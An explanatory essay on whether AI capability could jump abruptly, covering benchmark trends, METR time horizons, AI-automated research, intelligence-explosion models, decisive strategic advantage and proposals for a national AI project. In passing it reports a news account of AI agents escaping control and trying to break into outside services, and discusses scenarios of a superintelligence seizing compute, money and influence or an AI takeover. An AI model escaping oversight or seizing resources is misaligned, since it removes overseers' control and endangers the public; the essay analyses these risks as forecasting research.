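| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | Under 1 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 4 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 5 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 5 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 155.2 | 6 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 6 |

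AI development is well funded. Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* that the four companies planned to raise their capital spending by 77% in a year, though not all of that money goes on AI.

The top-scoring model changes often. OpenAI's GPT-4 held the top score for 352 days from March 2023, and no model since has held it for 100 days. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models between GPT-4 and June 2026, which stayed on top for a median of about seven weeks. Many of them replaced a model from the same company. In Epoch's scores, the lead passed between companies nine times in that period, and only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google ever held it. OpenAI was ahead about 86% of the time.

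Some of these changes are too small to mean much. Epoch's newer scores put Claude Fable 5 about 0.8 points above GPT-5.5 Pro, while an earlier edition put it 0.3 points below, and each score has a margin of error of around 3 points. The changes have continued. Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in November 2026 on a different index, compiled by the firm Artificial Analysis, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable 5.2 still led at its maximum setting, but that the top models tied at a more reasonable one.

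Followers stay close partly because some developers publish their models' weights, the trained numbers that anyone can copy and build on. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) compared these open-weight models with the best closed ones from January 2026 onwards. The gap averaged 8 points and the lag averaged four months, up from three in Epoch's October 2025 estimate. At 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take nearly seven months, so the lag depends on how one measures it.

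The measured gap between developers depends even more on the tests. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index so that 60% of the weight falls on tests with private questions or answers, which developers cannot train on. The Chinese technology site IT Home reported in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* that the gap between the leader and the strongest open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. That open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot had not yet published. The best model that people could download was 26 points behind the leader. Public tests may therefore overstate how well the followers perform, and the eight developers in the table may be further apart than they look.

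Narrow leads are good evidence that the field is contested, but weaker evidence that progress is smooth, because all eight developers could jump above the trend at the same time.

### The first reasoning models

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI found that the best score had been rising by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards. In a later analysis, with data to September 2026, it found a rise of 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training.

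AI Impacts' method shows whether this change began with a jump. GPT-4 scored 126.19 in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130.00 in June 2024, a rise of about 3.0 points a year. Twelve weeks later o1-preview scored 135.77:

(135.77 − 130.00) ÷ 3.0 − 0.23 ≈ 1.7 years

An earlier edition of the index, with slightly different scores, gives about 1.5 years. The jump equals only about nine months of progress at Epoch's figure of 6 points a year for ordinary models. All of these estimates are far below the ten years that AI Impacts requires.

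The earlier trend is also uncertain. Epoch's 90% range for GPT-4 runs from about 121 to 130. If GPT-4's true score was 129.3 or more, scores had hardly been rising before o1-preview, which came more than ten years ahead of the trend. A score that high is unlikely because it is near the top of the range, but AI Impacts would not call such a trend clear enough to establish a robust jump.

A ten-year jump was never a realistic possibility on the central figures. To be ten years ahead, o1-preview would have needed a score of about 161, which no model reached until GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. OpenAI would have had to make 19 months of the later, faster progress in 12 weeks. The trend is now steeper, at 14 points a year, so a ten-year jump would take even more points: 140, or almost four times the gain from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5. As with ImageNet, the field is so young and fast-moving that this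 measure leaves little room for a jump.

Comparing each new record with the usual step size is another way to look for jumps. The 17 records after GPT-4 raised the top score by 36 points. Two of them, o1-mini in September 2024 and o1 in December, added more than 6 points each. Both came from the same company, and together they made up 35% of the progress in more than three years. The other fifteen added 1.6 points on average, and none added more than 3.2. The margins of error are wide enough to change these sizes a good deal, but progress at the frontier was noticeably lumpy in late 2024, when the field already had many well-funded competitors.

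OpenAI's rivals caught up within months. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that scored 139.7, higher than either of OpenAI's September models. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 141.8 in February, within a point of o1. As with the copper-oxide superconductors, one group's new method started a faster trend that the others joined. Competition limited how long OpenAI could keep its lead, but it had not led anyone to release a weaker reasoning model earlier.

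Progress since then has been steadier. No record has been more than about six weeks ahead of the straight line that Epoch drew through the reasoning models, partly because Epoch fitted the line to those same records. GPT-6 Astra is a better test because it came out after Epoch had fitted the line. Extended to early September 2026, the line gives a score of 165.3, and Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, puts Astra at 166. This match is stronger evidence of smooth progress than the lack of a ten-year jump.

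### Task horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's capability by the length of the tasks it can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long people typically need for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR first times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software. It then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures to show how its chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and finds the task length at which that chance is 50%.

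These horizons have grown roughly exponentially, and faster in recent years. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's January 2026 figures, puts growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. A ten-year jump is practically impossible here, as it is on Epoch's index. If the horizon doubles every four months, ten years of growth is 30 doublings, which would turn a one-hour horizon into one of about 120,000 years.

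Smaller jumps should show up in principle, but recent estimates are unreliable because METR has too few long tasks. When a model succeeds at nearly every task, there are few failures from which to estimate the task length at which it would succeed half the time, so the result depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. In May 2026 METR estimated this length at 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. A sudden jump by the best model would therefore have been hard to distinguish from ordinary progress.

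The human testers' times are a second source of error. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data allowing for error in those times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons of individual models were much less certain, and a systematic error as large as the differences between testers would shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. At a doubling every four months, that is nearly five months of progress. Such an error could create or hide a jump if it differed between short and long tasks, but not if it shifted every model equally. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger testers.

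The scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that each tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. A model that improved quickly over the easier range would appear to have jumped.

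METR added much longer tasks in November 2026. In the title of the update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe capabilities as improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities continued to grow exponentially, but that the models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. For example, METR staff asked models to design new tests of AI and considered none of the designs useful. The smooth curve therefore mainly describes work that a computer can check, which is also the easiest work to train a model on.

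### Steep gains on single tests

Scores on single tests have risen much more abruptly. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which designs tests that are easy for people and hard for AI systems, released ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve in full. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) puts the best score by a leading model at the time at 0.5%. The foundation later reported scores of 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September. Astra also scored 99.9% that day with different supporting software, which uses OpenAI features for managing long tasks, but the 62.7% is the score comparable with the earlier ones.

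The size of this jump depends almost entirely on the earlier trend used for comparison. The March and July scores give a rate of about 89 points a year, which puts Astra three months ahead of trend. Even a perfect score would have been only eight months ahead. But if models had improved steadily from zero when GPT-4 appeared to 0.5% three years later, Opus 5 would have been nearly 180 years ahead of that trend. Neither estimate is very reliable, because the test is so new and its designers chose puzzles that existing models could not do.

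A score can also jump when the underlying ability is improving more steadily. If a puzzle needs 20 correct steps in a row, a system that gets each step right 77% of the time solves about one puzzle in 200. At 94% per step it solves 29% of them, and at 98% it solves 67%. This example is invented, and ARC-AGI-3 does not necessarily work this way, but it shows why both Christiano and Yudkowsky could cite such a jump as support. Christiano could point to the steady rise in reliability. Yudkowsky could reply that people want finished puzzles, and that below some level of reliability they get hardly any.

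Nobody could practise on ARC-AGI-3 before it existed, so prior effort was in one sense low, as it was in the small contests described earlier.

Hacking is harder to dismiss as a neglected task, because its results matter a great deal. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tracks the length of hacking tasks that AI systems can complete without help. Its report *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) found that recent models were ahead of the institute's earlier trend. That trend was short and already steep, so the models were ahead by months of progress, not decades. Developers may also have improved hacking ability largely as a by-product of training models to write software, and Christiano's argument allows by-products to change quickly. But that is little reassurance if a by-product is dangerous. According to PYMNTS, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously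 unknown serious flaws in the Firefox web browser during testing, and OpenAI restricted the model to approved security customers.

### What a composite index can hide

If a score is a plain average of fifty tests, a 60-point jump on one test raises it by 1.2 points. Epoch's method is more complicated, but it also combines many results, so some of its smoothness comes from the arithmetic and would exist even without rivalry between developers. For example, GPT-6 Astra's overall score of 166 doesn't show its large lead in mathematics, where Lee gives it a record 170, or its deficit in software engineering, where it scored 164 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167.

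Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody has a measure of AI ability on which each extra point always means the same improvement, as each extra degree does for temperature. A higher score is probably better, but a small increase could be a huge gain in ability or a trivial one. If he is right, Epoch's straight line shows that new models arrive in a predictable order at a predictable pace on those tests, but it cannot show that what they can do in the world grows as evenly. Alexander's example of an AI whose IQ triples every year has the same problem.

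An index can also leave out an important model. One of Epoch's tables lists the early Claude Mythos Preview, which reached the limit of METR's tasks, but gives it no score. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks that data on unreleased models rules out a single step up at Mythos with an otherwise unchanged rate of progress, though he notes that someone who looks only at public models can argue for it.

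Those data come from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR examined Anthropic's internal records from August to October 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main result, that scores on Anthropic's own version of the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% range 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes most of the change to the use of AI in Anthropic's research. After a year at that rate, the models would be about 0.9 years ahead of the old trend, which is again an acceleration rather than a jump.

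Outsiders cannot check the estimate because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds METR's warnings that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. Still, a forecaster who relied only on released models would have seen a straight-line trend while progress was apparently accelerating inside one company. Gradual progress can also be very fast. Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano now expects very rapid progress soon, with a takeover by AI systems possible within 6 to 12 months.

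Progress on everyday work looks smoother. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a report of November 2026, estimates how often the company's AI agents, programs that carry out a task on their own, complete its researchers' tasks. The estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. These gains are large but much less abrupt than those on ARC-AGI-3 over almost the same months. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that METR's chart greatly overstates the length of real tasks that AI can do, and that the overstatement is growing.

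This fits Grace's guess that progress is smoothest on the measures closest to what people want. However, it is only one company's estimate of its own work, and the average again hides differences between tasks. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks involving monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those involving writing the code that runs finished models.

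## Whether competition among AI developers rules out a jump in general capability

Eight developers have models within a few months of the best, and all of them would profit from a more useful model. If the gradualist argument applies to them, no developer should find a large gain that all the others have missed. The three main replies are that all the developers may be looking in the wrong place, that AI systems doing AI research may turn a small lead into a large one, and that one developer may come to dominate the others without any jump.

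### AI Impacts' review

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* covers eleven reasons to think AI might jump even though most technologies do not. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that humans can.) AI Impacts started from a low base rate, having confirmed only about five jumps of more than ten years' progress when it wrote the page, and found the arguments "uncompelling, but not decisively so".

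Some of the arguments for a jump work only if another jump has already happened. One example is that a developer with one AGI can run a huge number of copies, which looks like a sudden increase in the world's intelligence. AI Impacts replied that developers can copy any software cheaply. A new audio player can spread to millions of machines, but on each of them it replaces one that was slightly worse. Copying can make an existing jump larger, but it is hard to see how it could cause one.

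Another argument for a jump is that machines' skills are uneven compared with humans'. By the time self-driving cars are safe enough to replace human drivers everywhere, they may be far better than humans at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety could jump when people adopt them. AI Impacts replied that such jumps should then happen whenever one kind of process replaces another, yet large jumps are rare. People also combine their own skills with a machine's before it can replace them, as drivers already do with computer navigation. AI Impacts admitted that this does not work for every skill, since a human driver cannot gain a computer's speed.

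An example about guns gives the clearest version of the economic argument against a jump. Suppose that bullets now travel at 100 metres per second, and that a gun would be a hundred times more useful if they travelled at just over 500. Gun makers would pay almost a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Bullet speed would then jump without a jump in value for money, because buyers would pay a much higher price for the better gun.

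This example assumes that gun makers know where the threshold is, but the governments that considered building an atomic bomb did not know where theirs was. Like Grace's falling-cost model, it also limits only how much capability a developer gets for its money, so a developer could still make a sudden gain in capability by paying the full price.

Since the review, an AI Impacts survey has found more jumps than Grace had expected. The review's researchers had not investigated whether AlphaZero was a jump, but they said they would expect more jumps around AGI if recent AI progress included a substantial one on a metric that people had already been working on. AlphaFold 2 arguably meets this condition, though it was far ahead only of the older trend, not the latest one. A single ambiguous case is weak evidence, but by the review's own standard a jump now looks somewhat more likely.

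### A different kind of algorithm

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, thinks all the leading developers are working on the wrong kind of algorithm. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he predicts that large language models, the systems behind today's leading products, will never be able to found a company and grow it to $1 billion in annual revenue without human help. He expects someone to discover a simpler and much more powerful way for machines to learn.

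His evidence is the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, which he regards as a single learning algorithm that starts out more or less random and consists of about 100 million similar units. Its design must be simple enough to fit in the genome, yet without modification it let people invent farming, computers and rockets, none of which they needed on the African savannah. Nobody knows how the cortex works, so at least one powerful learning algorithm remains undiscovered.

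Byrnes expects progress to be very abrupt once such an algorithm does anything impressive. He guesses that getting from there to superintelligence, AI that works things out much better and faster than humans in essentially every field, would take zero to 30 person-years of research and at most two calendar years. AI 2027, a scenario of rapid progress, assumes millions of person-years for the same gap. Byrnes also thinks one consumer graphics card might be enough to train a human-level system from scratch.

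Language models became useful early because they imitate human writing, but he thinks this also limits them to roughly what humans already know. A brain-like system would have to build up its understanding from scratch, as AlphaZero did with Go. Most of the work would go into reaching the human level, and passing it would take little more. Until then, language models would do better at everything the system could do, so it would attract little money or attention.

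Byrnes challenges Christiano's account of innovations, in which a new approach starts out worse than the old one and draws in money and workers as it improves. He agrees about the poor start but thinks the new approach would overtake everything else almost as soon as investors noticed it. If he is right, competition among today's developers makes the problem slightly worse, because better language models raise the standard a newcomer must reach before it attracts attention.

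The obvious objection is that somebody would have found such an algorithm by now. Byrnes concedes that people rarely make sudden breakthroughs of enormous commercial value that were possible many years earlier. His examples of overlooked opportunities include wheeled suitcases, Bitcoin, a newly shaped baseball bat and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. He also mentions the Riemann Hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics with a $1 million prize. Its proof might be short and elegant but still very hard to find.

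Most of these examples are weak precedents for AI because few people were looking for the improvements. Better suitcases and baseball bats never attracted anything like the money that now goes into AI. The copper-oxide superconductors are a closer precedent, because physicists had missed them during decades of searching. But several laboratories shared that advance, and none of them kept the lead for long.

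Byrnes himself says people have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to work out the brain's algorithm. A jump here would therefore be more like the transatlantic flight of 1919, when a great deal of effort had no effect on the record until a new method crossed a threshold. Someone counting competitors or research budgets would not have predicted that jump.

Byrnes's estimate of 30 person-years is much harder to defend than his claim that the algorithm exists. Language models also have a simple core, which a specialist could explain in a few dozen pages, yet developers needed years of engineering to make them as good as they are. Byrnes replies that progress can be gradual only if some obstacle is slow to remove and keeps the system well short of superintelligence while still letting it do impressive things, and he cannot think of one. In a note added in July 2026, he attributes the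 long run of small improvements in language models to their dependence on data and computing power, a dependence he does not expect brain-like AI to share. But failing to think of an obstacle is weak evidence that there is none, since engineers often learn what the obstacles are only when they start building.

Competition might still affect what happens afterwards. If the work takes 30 person-years and divides evenly, a team of 15 would need two years and a company that assigned 300 people would need about five weeks. Byrnes thinks that tens of thousands of groups could train such a system once its design was known, so the first group would have a short lead unless it kept the method secret. He fears that a short lead would be enough for the first superintelligence to seize computing power, money and influence that nobody had yet secured, and use them to gain more.

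### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky argues that a small change to a chimpanzee-like brain added many abilities at once. Natural selection favoured human brains that were good at chipping flint, making water pouches and outwitting other humans, and the same brains could learn enough physics, chemistry and metallurgy to build a nuclear power station. If he is right, AI developers could also come across a small change that adds many abilities at once.

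Christiano answered that AI developers, unlike natural selection, aim for usefulness, so they should find the intermediate versions that evolution skipped. AI Impacts agreed, and expected that someone aiming for human-like success could make agents with chimpanzee-sized brains that were humanlike but somewhat less capable. It also doubted that individual intelligence explains why humans have been so much more successful than chimpanzees. People may have succeeded because language let them share and accumulate discoveries, in which case a lone human has less of an advantage over a lone chimpanzee than achievements such as power stations suggest.

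Christiano also pointed out that the more plausible his explanation was to begin with, the less the human case should shift a forecast. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance that intelligence is inherently jumpy, and assumes that if it is, the human leap was certain. If they think evolution's different aims had a 70% chance of producing the leap anyway, learning about humans and chimpanzees should raise the 10% only to about 14%. If they think that chance was 10%, it should rise to about 53%. Yudkowsky complained that Christiano never showed why evolution's aims should be given the higher chance of producing the leap. That remains a matter of judgement, and the number of AI companies has no bearing on it.

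A related argument is that because human brains are about three times as large as those of chimpanzees, a modest increase in computing power might make an AI system disproportionately better. Competition does provide a good answer to this argument. AI Impacts reasoned that if extra hardware were a cheap way to improve AI, developers would already be using extremely large amounts of it by the time they reached any given level of capability, and current spending on data centres supports this. AI Impacts allowed one exception, that a new algorithm might suddenly make existing hardware far more useful. Byrnes describes this same possibility, so the argument from brain size depends on his.

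### When AI does the research

Developers already use AI to write code and run experiments. If AI systems could do all of the research, each improvement would make them better researchers, and progress might keep accelerating. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) examines whether this could happen through better software alone, with a fixed stock of computer chips.

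In the model, better AI does research faster, but researchers make the easy discoveries first, so each further gain takes more work. The balance between these effects depends on *r*, the number of times software doubles in capability each time the total research ever done doubles. If *r* is 3, one doubling of software takes a third of a doubling of total research, which multiplies the total by 1.26. The next doubling of software takes 1.26 times as much work as the last, but the AI doing the work is now twice as productive, so it takes 1.26 ÷ 2 = 0.63 times as long. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before.

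The table gives this formula's results for several values of *r*, using Eth and Davidson's illustrative assumption that the first doubling takes a month.

| Value of *r* | Time for each doubling compared with the last | Progress in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 5 doublings |
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 6 doublings |
| 1 | The same | 12 doublings |
| 1.4 | 18% shorter | Runs into physical limits within 6 months |
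| 2.4 | 33% shorter | Runs into physical limits within about 3 months |

Whether *r* is above 1 therefore matters a great deal. Eth and Davidson used estimates that Epoch AI made by comparing gains in the efficiency of algorithms with growth in the number of researchers working on them. The central estimate was 1.4 for image recognition (with a range from 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for a standard kind of optimisation problem, and 1.6 for how much data programs need when they learn by trial and error. After allowing for improvements that these figures miss, Eth and Davidson guessed that *r* is between 1 and 4 for AI software as a whole.

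That guess is quite uncertain. The range for image recognition includes values above and below 1, and Epoch AI measured the computing power needed to train programs, while the model concerns the computing power needed to run them. Research also requires experiments, which use computing power, and each new system may take months to train. Eth and Davidson thought these obstacles would slow progress but not necessarily stop it from accelerating, since better algorithms also reduce the computing power needed for experiments and training.

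Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, by Davidson and Houlden, estimates that once AI has fully automated AI research, there is about a 60% chance of at least three years of progress at the recent rate within one year, and about a 20% chance of at least ten years' progress. AI Impacts' method would count ten years of progress in one year as a nine-year jump, which is too small for it to record. So even researchers who take a software explosion seriously give less than a 20% chance to a jump of ten years or more in the first year after full automation. Davidson and Houlden estimate that developers would need either a 10^30-fold gain in efficiency or, more likely, "a major paradigm shift" to get 30 years of progress in one year. They note that Erdil and Barnett doubt that such an explosion would last beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms, while the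 forecast behind AI 2027 is faster than most of Davidson and Houlden's own range.

A software explosion need not involve a sudden step, since each gain could be only a little faster than the last, but it could still open a large gap between rivals. Suppose two developers follow the same path two months apart, and the first doubling again takes a month. Five months after the leader automates its research, its software would have about twice the follower's capability if *r* is 0.7, and about 200 times if *r* is 1.4. Competition keeps the gap in time short, but it does not prevent a large gap in capability if *r* is well above 1.

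AI Impacts rejected the argument from feedback because such feedback loops are common and very rarely grow fast enough, for long enough, to dominate everything else. It said that quantitative models suggesting very fast growth could change its view. Eth and Davidson have since produced such a model, but its result depends on a number that nobody has measured for the relevant research.

### How much AI speeds up research now

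In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research its system Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. On the scale that Anthropic borrowed from Epoch AI, "leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

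IT Home, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), reports that Anthropic based the 26% figure on about 15,000 research tasks from its July work records, sorted into 542 categories. Claude studied how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded the level of automation. Using Claude to grade Claude may have inflated the result, but this bias would have to have grown a great deal in six months to explain the whole rise.

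Even if the 26% figure is accurate, it does not imply a large increase in speed. If Claude took over 26% of the research time completely and nothing else changed, the work would take 74% as long, making it about 1.35 times as fast. The true increase could be larger, because Claude also helps with tasks that it does not lead. Doubling the speed this way would require removing half of the human time. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the main thing slowing Anthropic's work is now the need for people to review everything Claude writes. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not believe AI had doubled its speed.

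METR's later estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up in Anthropic's progress is consistent with this, since the effect is substantial but not runaway. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham et al., 2026) notes that AI, like most technologies, has long contributed to its own development, but counts acceleration as self-sustaining only if AI keeps speeding up progress without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. The paper also rejects the common assumption that full automation would be enough. The table above supports this, because fully automated research slows down whenever *r* is below 1.

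Nobody can yet test this condition on a leading developer, because spending on computing has been growing quickly at the same time. The test may also come late. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models self-improvement with a reproduction number like the one epidemiologists use for diseases. If the number is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger amount of progress in the next development cycle. With a value of 1.05, the effect of an improvement would be only 16% larger after three cycles but more than four times as large after thirty. A developer could therefore pass the critical point of 1 without noticing anything unusual. Progress could also be very fast for other reasons while the number was still below 1.

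### A modest lead

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) argued that gradual progress would not prevent one project from dominating the world. He accepted, for the sake of argument, Christiano's picture of a transition like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times as fast. He still put the chance that a single project would gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more.

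Based on military history, he thought that any great power after the Industrial Revolution could have conquered the world if it had pulled 30 years ahead of everyone else. The best warships of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and fighter aircraft could easily defeat those built 30 years earlier. If progress were 10 times as fast, a three-year lead would give the same advantage, and at 100 times as fast, a lead of about four months would be enough.

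A project could win such a lead without producing more ideas than all the others combined. In Kokotajlo's model, every project can use public ideas and keep its own discoveries secret. The project with the most secrets has the most ideas to work with, so it moves fastest and its lead grows. He expected leaks and spying to increase much less than the pace of research. Soviet spies were inside the Manhattan Project, but the Soviet Union still needed four more years to build a bomb. AI companies could also survive for years on investors' money without selling their best work. Britain tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology from spreading, but he thought a whole economy leaks far more than one company does.

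A few months later he found a mistake that, as far as he could tell, none of his critics had noticed. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), he explains that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If two identical cars join a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows as they accelerate, but they stay three seconds apart. If most of the acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars equally, the gap in seconds shrinks.

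Suppose the world produces 100 ideas a year and the leader holds 300 secret ones, a three-year lead. If progress becomes ten times as fast, the world produces 1,000 ideas a year and the same 300 secrets give the leader a lead of less than four months. To regain a three-year lead, it would need 2,700 more secrets. If it produces 10% of the world's ideas and keeps them all secret, that would take 27 years, even if its rivals keep no secrets.

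Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong, and that there is a strong automatic tendency against a decisive lead when many projects share the progress. He still believed that a lead of four months to three years could be decisive, and that such leads are fairly common. He also thought that a single company with about 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a transition lasting several years would probably have enough for a decisive lead. The larger that share, the less the leader depends on ideas its rivals can also use. The number of competitors is therefore almost irrelevant compared with concentration, since the other 70% could be split among seven small rivals or seventy.

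The leads among today's AI developers are about six months or less on Epoch AI's index, which is at best near the bottom of Kokotajlo's original range for a decisive lead. By his rule, a six-month lead would be decisive only if progress were about 60 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution, and by then the lead would probably have shrunk. Christiano thought a major country could plausibly pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but he doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that a company would not need to fight its government if it could gain control of it through lobbying, activism and underhand methods.

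### What to watch for

Steady progress in language models is weak evidence about whether Byrnes is right, because he expects it to continue until a different algorithm arrives. His prediction that language models will never run a large business without help is easier to test. His case would lose its main premise if they did so, and would become stronger if they stalled well short of it while spending kept rising. The early history of any rival algorithm would also be evidence. Gradualists expect companies to use and fund it while it is still worse than language models at most things, whereas Byrnes expects it to go from solving toy problems to beating language models within two years, perhaps within weeks.

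Psychologists could settle part of the dispute about chimpanzees without waiting for AI. AI Impacts wanted to know whether individual humans are radically better than apes on particular measures of thinking, how much of human success comes from sharing discoveries, and how closely brain size is related to specific skills. A very large individual advantage in abilities that evolution clearly favoured in both species would support Yudkowsky, because Christiano could no longer argue that evolution was selecting for something else.

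For AI research, the most useful figure would be the pace of progress at a developer whose computing power and staff had stopped growing. A continuing slowdown there would suggest that *r* is below 1. Comparing the automation index with the pace of progress would also help. If Claude led 60% of Anthropic's research and the work still went less than twice as fast, human review or the wait for experiments would be holding it back, and developers that were behind would have time to catch up.

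Kokotajlo's corrected model implies that the gap in months between the best unreleased systems at the top two companies should shrink as progress speeds up. Measuring that gap would test the model. A gap that stayed the same would mean a growing difference in capability, and a lengthening one would be strong evidence that competition was failing to hold the leader back. Release dates cannot show the gap, since a company may keep its best system to itself. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its employees', but measuring the gap would require evaluators with that kind of access at two rival companies at once.

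## Whether a single AI project could recreate the conditions of the bomb

In Kokotajlo's corrected model, a project's share of the world's research matters more than how many rivals it has. A government could raise that share quickly by merging the leading developers into one national project, as the United States did when it put its nuclear research under the army in 1942. If the bomb was developed abruptly because one actor controlled almost all the effort, such a project might make AI advance abruptly too, even if the field is highly competitive now.

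### Proposals for a state project

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Executive Summary* (2024) contains the best-known official proposal. The Commission, which advises Congress, made its first of 32 recommendations that Congress fund a programme like the Manhattan Project for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. Congress would let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would give the project a "DX rating", the highest priority in the American system for allocating industrial supplies, so manufacturers would have to fill its orders before others. The Commission did not propose merging the companies, so the programme would concentrate money on a goal without reducing the number of competitors.

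In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of Situational Awareness (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast that by 2027 or 2028 the leading laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He suggested a joint venture or a relationship like the one between the Pentagon and Boeing, and did not think the army would necessarily employ the researchers. He argued that private companies could not keep foreign spies out, and that no chief executive should control something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal.

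Aschenbrenner bases his forecast on the history of the bomb. American officials did little after physicists warned them in 1939, and at first gave Enrico Fermi only $6,000 for his research. Once most scientists believed a bomb was possible, the full project soon followed. Aschenbrenner expected a similar change of mind about AI after a frightening demonstration, such as a system hacking critical infrastructure by itself. Something a little like that has since happened. InternetUA's *Якщо “бульбашка” ШІ лусне* (2026) reports that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped control and tried to break into outside services, and that a group of House Democrats then called for hearings.

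President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. His administration compared it to the Manhattan Project but organized it differently. The Department of Energy combines federal scientific data with the national laboratories' supercomputers so that AI can speed up research, and private developers take part as partners while still competing with one another.

News reports up to the end of October 2026 describe no merger of American developers. That month Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* says the force has 120 days to report on the risks of AI and on standards for advanced models, and may consider whether laboratories should have to tell the government about security breaches. The force has no statutory authority (Stan, *Trump names four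 officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, 2026). After its first meeting, Clayton talked about carrying out the companies' existing voluntary commitments and staying in dialogue with them, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). These plans all assume that the companies remain separate.

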